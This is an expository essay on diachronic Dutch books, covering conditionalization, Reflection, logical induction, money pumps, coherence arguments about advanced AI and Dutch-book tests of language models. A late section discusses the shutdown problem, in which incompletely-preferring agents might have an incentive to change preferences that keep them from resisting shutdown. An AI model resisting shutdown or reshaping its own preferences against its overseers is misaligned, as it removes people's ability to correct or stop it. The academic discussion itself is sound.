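A person can lose money by changing their mind without being irrational. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (2019) gives the example of someone who buys a $1 bet on a proposition for $0.60, receives evidence that lowers their credence to 0.4, and then buys a $1 bet against it for $0.60. Together, the two bets guarantee a loss of $0.20. But no bookie could have foreseen this loss, because the evidence might have raised the person's credence instead. For a Dutch strategy, the bookie needs instructions at the start that guarantee the agent a loss whatever the agent learns.

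Those instructions depend on the agent's plan. Before selling the first bet, the bookie has to know whether the agent's credence after learning E will be above or below 0.6, because this determines the direction of the bets. Bas van Fraassen concluded that an agent with no rule for changing their credences escapes the strategy. Vineberg adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a side bet can sometimes protect the bookie against an agent who may not follow their rule. This requires the agent to have a definite credence that they will depart from the rule in a particular way, and the argument gives no reason to have one.

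The blog post *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) accepts van Fraassen's point and limits the norm to plans. If people know what they might learn and have a plan for each possibility, their plans should match their conditional credences. Vineberg thinks it is better to conditionalize than to avoid the Dutch book by having no rule. That may be right, but the Dutch book argument doesn't establish it.

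Lewis's strategy also requires the possible evidence to form a partition, which is a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. Gallow shows that without this assumption people can lose money *by* conditionalizing. Suppose an object is a green sphere, a green cube or a blue sphere. A participant will either see its colour or feel its shape, and knows that this will reveal either that it is green or that it is a sphere. Knowing this, the participant has credence 1/3 in each of the three possibilities. The two pieces of evidence overlap because both are true of a green sphere, and conditionalizing on either one raises the credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a $1 bet on a green sphere from the participant for about $0.33 beforehand and sell it back for $0.50 afterwards.

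An obvious reply is that the participant also learns whether the light is on. A green cube means a lit room and a blue sphere means a dark one, since otherwise the participant would learn something the friend has ruled out. If a coin toss decides the lighting for a green sphere, then someone who conditionalizes on "the light is on and the object is green" keeps a credence of 1/3 in a green sphere, and the Dutch book no longer works. Gallow answers that people may respond to evidence without being able to tell exactly what evidence they have, as Timothy Williamson argues happens in inexact perception. If such cases exist, then for anyone who wants to avoid a Dutch book, the best response to "it is green" depends on what else they might have learned. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, uses only the earlier credences and the evidence itself. Gallow concludes that people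 who accept this rule can't also hold that a rational agent is never open to a diachronic Dutch book.

Lewis also assumed that whatever the agent learns is true. If the agent and the bookie both become certain of E by mistake, and A is also false, the agent collects $0.60 on the bet against E and keeps the $0.40 for the bet on A, finishing $0.30 ahead. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, repairs the strategy by making the later bet conditional on E too. The bookie buys back the conditional bet on A for $0.40, whatever the two of them then believe. An agent who is certain of E thinks this price fair, and an agent who is certain that E is false expects the bet to be called off, so has no objection to it. The agent now loses $0.10 even if both of them are mistaken about E. The proof is in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022).

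Evidence can also have a prior credence of 0, such as the exact point at which a spinner stops. We then can't calculate the conditional credence by dividing by the credence in E. *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2017) uses Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability to prove the theorem and its converse for many such cases. Rescorla later extended both results to evidence that may be false.

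Experience often makes people more confident of something without making them certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating credences in such cases. Suppose a glimpse in poor light raises someone's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.8, and their credence in A is 0.6 given E and 0.2 given not-E. Jeffrey's rule keeps those conditional credences and changes only their weights, so the new credence in A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Armendt published a Dutch strategy against planned departures from the rule in 1980, and Skyrms later gave another, along with a converse. In Skyrms's version, the agent first has the glimpse and then finds out whether E is true. Gallow notes that applying the result to someone who will only ever have the glimpse requires a further premise.

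### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same kind of strategy to defend a principle he called Reflection, according to which a person's current credence in A, given that their credence in A at some later time will be r, should be r. It follows that today's credence should equal the average of the credences the person might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks their credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. Reflection requires their credence today to be 0.4.

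Van Fraassen's book is Lewis's strategy with E as the proposition "tomorrow my credence in A will be 0.4". An agent whose credence in A given E is 0.6 violates Reflection. If the agent's credence in E is 0.5, the same four bets produce the same loss of $0.10. The agent doesn't need a plan, because if E is true, 0.4 will be the agent's fair price tomorrow.

Yet it often seems reasonable to violate Reflection. Christensen described a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose a woman has credence 0.1 that she can fly and is certain that a drug she has just taken will raise it to 0.9 by tomorrow. Today she will sell a bet that pays $1 if she can fly for $0.10, and tomorrow she will buy it back for $0.90, losing $0.80 whether or not she can fly. To obey Reflection, she would already need a credence of 0.9. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly, so it would be absurd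 for her to raise her credence to avoid the loss.

In William Talbott's example of ordinary forgetting, a woman who had spaghetti last night is now 0.99 confident that she did. She expects to forget the meal within a year and then to have a credence of only 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. Today she would pay $0.99 for a bet that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night, and next year she would sell it for $0.10. But surely expecting to forget the meal is no reason to doubt now that she ate it.

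Briggs (2009) collects further cases in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is about to report how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that if he says "heads" you will become certain of heads. If Persi doesn't know, he still has an even chance of being right. Your credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, but Reflection requires it to be 1.

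Van Fraassen (1995) still defended Reflection against such examples, comparing most of them to Ulysses foreseeing what the Sirens' song would do to his mind. This defence no longer relied on Dutch books. But Spohn (2023) treats it as well known by now that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

### Keeping conditionalization without Reflection

If a sure loss over time doesn't show that the woman who took the drug is irrational, it is unclear why it should show that someone who plans not to conditionalize is irrational. Christensen rejected both arguments. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in rain and Bob has credence 0.4. A bookie can sell Ann a $1 bet on rain for $0.60 and buy one from Bob for $0.40, and together they lose $0.20 whether or not it rains. Their combined loss shows only that they disagree, and neither has to be irrational. Christensen holds that a person's earlier and later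 credences may differ in the same harmless way.

Briggs replies that people need to make inferences and plans, and can't do so if their earlier and later beliefs fit together no better than two strangers' beliefs. They may change their minds, but they shouldn't adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense from their present point of view. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that people whose evidence gets worse should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, partly because dropping those beliefs exposes them to simple Dutch books.

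The comparison with Ann and Bob is also weaker for plans than for later opinions. Someone whose credence in A given E is 0.6, but who plans to have credence 0.4 in A after learning E, has both attitudes at the same time. Vineberg sees a tension between them, though a milder one than in a violation of the probability axioms. The woman who took the drug only predicts her later credence and doesn't endorse it. This distinction between planning and predicting seems the most promising reason to treat the two cases differently, but it supports conditionalization only as a rule for plans.

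Christopher Hitchcock looks for the difference in what the bookie has to know. In Talbott's example, the bookie has to remember the first bet to know which bet to offer a year later. The woman must have forgotten that bet as well as the dinner, since otherwise she could work out from it what she ate. Hitchcock argues that losing to a better-informed bookie is not a sign of irrationality. His argument covers the dinner example but not the drug example, in which the woman's memory is intact and the bookie has no information that she lacks.

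Rescorla points out that van Fraassen's strategy works only if the bookie can tell what the agent's later credence is. Suppose it is 0.4, but the bookie believes otherwise and doesn't buy the last bet. If A is true, the agent has spent $0.70 and collects $1.20, a gain of $0.50. People can be wrong about their own credences too, so the agent may share the bookie's mistake. Once we count such mistakes among the possible cases, Rescorla's converse theorem shows that an agent who conditionalizes and obeys the axioms faces no sure loss, even if they violate Reflection. Agents who plan to update in any other way still face one. Rescorla says that similar reasoning applies when the agent is certain beforehand of their later credence, as with the drug, but doesn't spell it out.

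Zollman and Dorst doubt that people can safely violate Reflection just because they don't know their own credences. They imagine an agent who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5, but she won't know that it has. Her credence today is 0.5 and her expected credence for tomorrow is 0.75, so she violates Reflection. The bookie buys a $1 bet on heads from her for $0.50 today. If her price tomorrow is still $0.50, he sells her two such bets. She loses $0.50 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

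She could escape by noticing her own price, since she would quote $0.50 only if the coin had landed tails. She would then become certain of tails, so her violation would end as soon as she acted on it. No book is possible if the bookie must settle every offer in advance. Zollman and Dorst conclude that violations like hers can last only if people don't reliably act on their credences, and they leave open what should count as a Dutch book against such people. None of this helps the woman who took the drug if she knows her own credences throughout, because the bookie can settle both of her bets in advance.

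Briggs accepts that violating Reflection can lead to a sure loss, but denies that every Dutch book reveals incoherence, here meaning beliefs that conflict with one another. Some reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. For example, it is incoherent to believe both A and not-A, but believing that one has such a pair of beliefs is only self-doubt and may well be justified.

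To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs fixes the bets by the agent's actual credences and then considers every possible case, including those where the agent's credences are different. If the bets lose in every case, the agent is incoherent. Lewis's bets lose whether or not E is true, so they reveal incoherence. In van Fraassen's Dutch book, the last bet depends on the agent's later credence. If the drug fails, the woman never buys back the bet for $0.90, and if she can't fly, she keeps the $0.10 she was paid for it. Her bets therefore don't lose in every case and reveal only self-doubt.

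Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that this test classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence, and Rescorla agrees. Suppose the woman will also learn tomorrow, correctly and with certainty, what her credence is. The test covers only cases in which what she learns is true, and she loses money in all of them. She is therefore incoherent by this test, though she has as good a reason to distrust the drug as before.

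Briggs's replacement for Reflection doesn't depend on this test. Given some idealizing assumptions, including that agents know their own current credences, Briggs proves from the probability axioms that agents should obey Reflection if they are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Other agents should subtract from r the amount by which they expect it to exceed the credence they would have if they conditionalized on true evidence. For Persi that amount is 0.05, which gives the right credence of 0.95. The woman who took the drug expects to be 0.8 too confident, so her credence that she can fly stays at 0.1.

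## Dutch books for limited reasoners and AI agents

If a set of bets counts as a Dutch book whenever it loses the bettor money in every logically possible case, the certainty axiom requires credence 1 in every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no person or computer can meet it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Because the claim is mathematical, the probability axioms require everyone to have credence 1 in it if it is true, just as they do for 1 + 1 = 2, and credence 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit and has credence 0.1 therefore faces a sure loss against a bookie who has calculated it, even though 0.1 seems the sensible credence for that person.

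Hacking suggested in 1967 that a logical implication should constrain people's credences only once they have proved it. In effect, this adds impossible cases that nobody has yet ruled out to the list. The bookie's bets then no longer count as a Dutch book, but a credence of 0.99 that the digit is a 7 becomes as acceptable as a credence of 0.1.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues look for a standard between these two. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens once a day, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process of deduction publishes a growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders see the prices so far and place their orders. Each trader must use a strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power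 of n.

Each day, we can work out what a trader's holdings would be worth in every case that the published theorems don't yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay bounded. If no efficient trader can exploit the market, its prices form a logical inductor.

Suppose that each day the market quotes 0.6 and 0.5 for a new pair of claims that the published theorems already show to be incompatible. A trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.10 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least $0.10 a day. These gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't make this mistake forever. It can still make it a million times, and each time it is open to an ordinary Dutch book. The new criterion allows limited losses and excludes opponents who would need too long to find their bets.

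Logical inductors exist, and a computer can run one. The construction also requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy below $0.50 and sell at $0.50 or above, and so would trade at any price. If the orders instead shrink to nothing as the price approaches $0.50, the trader does nothing at $0.50. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

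In the limit, the prices of a logical inductor obey the probability axioms. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one a day, the market eventually prices each one near $1 on its day, even if its proof appears much later. For digits of pi that no efficient method can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near $0.10. The market also comes to treat its later prices as more reliable than its current ones, much as Reflection requires.

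All this takes a great deal of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". Their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select what to compute next. Its good properties emerge only in the long run, with poor guarantees of how soon. Because the criterion also concerns only the long run, it can't be used to assess a credence held on a particular day. Changing the prices on the first million days makes no difference to whether a market is a logical inductor, so a mathematician who is 99 per cent sure of a conjecture can't use the criterion to tell whether that is too confident.

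### From Dutch books to money pumps

Some writers on AI safety use sure losses to predict how advanced AI will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and accepting such trades is incompetent. Advanced AI will therefore behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Stephen Omohundro sketched this argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which argues that agents who avoid dominated strategies must weigh their utilities by probabilities in a consistent way. In this debate, "coherent" often means "maximizing expected utility", which is a much stronger condition than having credences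 that allow no Dutch book.

Dutch books can support only part of this conclusion, because they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences. The equivalent for preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable given the agent's preferences but together leave it worse off for certain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. It loses three cents even though it was never uncertain about anything and its credences may be flawless.

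Abraham Wald's complete class theorem applies to choices as well as probabilities. Suppose an umbrella is worth 6 to an agent if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, a raincoat is worth 5 and 3, and going without either is worth 0 and 9. The raincoat is worse than the umbrella in both cases, so no credence in rain makes it the best choice. The umbrella is best if the credence in rain is at least 5/11, and going without is best if it is at most 5/11. In general, if agents can also choose at random between options, every option that isn't dominated maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. The proof uses a separating plane, like the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem. But the theorem assumes the utilities, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

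### Agents with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step of the argument about AI, which is that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can describe them as maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this description fits an agent exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only credences. Wald's theorem applies only to agents that can already rank every outcome.

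That assumption includes the axiom of completeness, which says that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it prefers neither option, with or without the dollar, its preferences have a gap, and no utility function can represent them.

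This agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. If it has the egg and a dollar, it may swap both for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, since it has no preference between the options in either swap. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow these swaps but never require them. The agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee what trades it will face.

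Elga's objection to separate buying and selling prices applies here too, because the policy's treatment of the second swap depends on a past choice. The objection matters if the question is what rationality requires. For a prediction about AI, it may be enough that developers could train an agent to follow the policy.

One could reply that Thornley is only objecting to wording, since every theorem has assumptions and short summaries omit some. He accepts that agents with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. The dispute is therefore about whether advanced AI will have complete preferences. Bales suspects that a money pump does support completeness when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

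In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) offer a different reason to expect completeness. They imagine choosing a pizza together, where each can veto any swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni.

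Both can do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, these promises could leave one of them worse off, so they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works for a single agent with gaps like these, so such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences.

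They present this as a sketch and list several problems. For example, John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and they plan ahead when signing the contract but ignore the future when they trade. The sketch also starts from an agent that refuses every swap unless it strictly prefers the result. Thornley's agent could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and its policy would stop it from going back to mushroom. It can therefore make this gain without completing its preferences, although nothing guarantees that it will.

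The dispute matters for AI safety. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down and no reason to resist. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have an incentive to change the preferences that stop it from resisting shutdown.

### Does exploitability predict behaviour?

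Besides completeness, the four axioms include continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a definite benefit. Bales finds no money pump for continuity. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of infinite suffering violates the axiom, but it gets something it wants for its penny, so it faces no guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that competent agents always avoid exploitation. Suppose a company board has three members, where Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's majority votes then form a cycle, yet many companies do well with boards that vote this way. To exploit a cycle, an opponent has to know about it and control the right goods. Real opponents more often use force, fraud or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those.

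Removing every exploitable preference also takes computing power and development effort that could go into making the AI better at something else. An AI may even have reason not to remove such preferences from its successors. If it has cyclic preferences and prefers C to A, it has reason not to build a successor that would pay to get A instead of C. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often meets, but not all the way.

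Even an AI that maximized expected utility could behave in any way. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that, for any series of actions, some utility function ranks that series above every other. The agent that paid three cents to get its apple back might have valued a quince most in the first minute, a pear in the second and an apple in the third. On that description, it got what it wanted each time. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense of steering the world towards some outcome.

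Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents are unlikely to remove their inconsistencies by acquiring such strange utility functions. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a figure in between. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively, as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

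This seems right about the direction of change, but it assumes the agent starts with fairly ordinary preferences. AI Impacts, in a page written mainly by Grace, adds that the agent must be able to notice the inconsistency and change its preferences, and must face losses large enough to make that worthwhile. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Bales likewise argues that a useful prediction needs independent evidence about what an AI's goals will be.

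### Dutch books against language models

Language models state probabilities when asked, so researchers can check whether the answers allow a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this with questions about future events in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its smaller Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. Stronger models now exist.

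There were 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. A claim and its negation should have probabilities that sum to 1, a narrower claim shouldn't be more probable than a broader one, and two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability. Gemini broke all three when it answered related questions in separate chats:

| Gemini's first answer | Its answer in another chat | Sure loss on $1 bets |
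|---|---|---|
| A Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election: 0.50 | Someone who is not a Democrat will win it: 0.55 | $0.05 |
| Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 0.60 | Russia will control at least 75%: 0.80 | At least $0.20 |
| A conflict between India and Pakistan will cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 0.03 | Its death toll will reach four figures before 2027: 0.10 | $0.07 |

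When the models answered related questions in separate chats, the violation rate was above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and rule. The rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma when the questions were in one chat, where the models could see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but don't carry a stable set of probabilities from one chat to the next.

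The high rates for separate chats call for some caution because any difference, however small, counted as a violation. The models' outputs were also partly random, so the same question could get two different answers. Some of the paired wordings also differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 0.70 for "block" and 0.60 for "strike down" allow no Dutch book.

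Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), had argued that incoherent answers are unavoidable for a system that predicts the next word. Such a system gives each possible answer a probability of coming next, and in the simplest version it outputs the most probable one. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and the model divides its confidence between three hypotheses about how likely they are:

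| | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis with weight 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hypothesis with weight 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis with weight 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Most probable answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The second and third hypotheses agree only about "A or B", so that is the only proposition on which they together outweigh the first. The model will pay $0.70 in total for the bets on A and B, sell the bet on "A or B" for $0.30, and lose $0.40 in every case. A person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages, which obey the axioms. Goldstein constructs a money pump in the same way, using a model that is unsure which order of preference to express.

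The argument assumes that the model spreads its probability over several answers because it is unsure which hypothesis is true. But a model that can reason before it answers could first calculate the average and then be almost certain that "0.21" should come next. Another test by Filbry and colleagues suggests that models can do this kind of calculation. They gave Gemma all the probabilities it needed to identify an invented protein from one measurement. The correct credences were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, but gave the correct figures when it could reason first. Goldstein's argument therefore describes a way models can fail, but "never" is too strong.

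Goldstein also allows that a model may be coherent within one conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. If it gave 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, the natural continuation for "A or B" is 0.7. On this view, each conversation has its own agent. Two chats with conflicting answers are then like Ann and Bob, whose combined loss on their bets about rain didn't make either irrational. The comparison fails if both chats bet the same owner's money, since the owner bears the whole loss.

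Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. But he acknowledges that an AI could escape them by keeping a record of its earlier trades in the text it works from.
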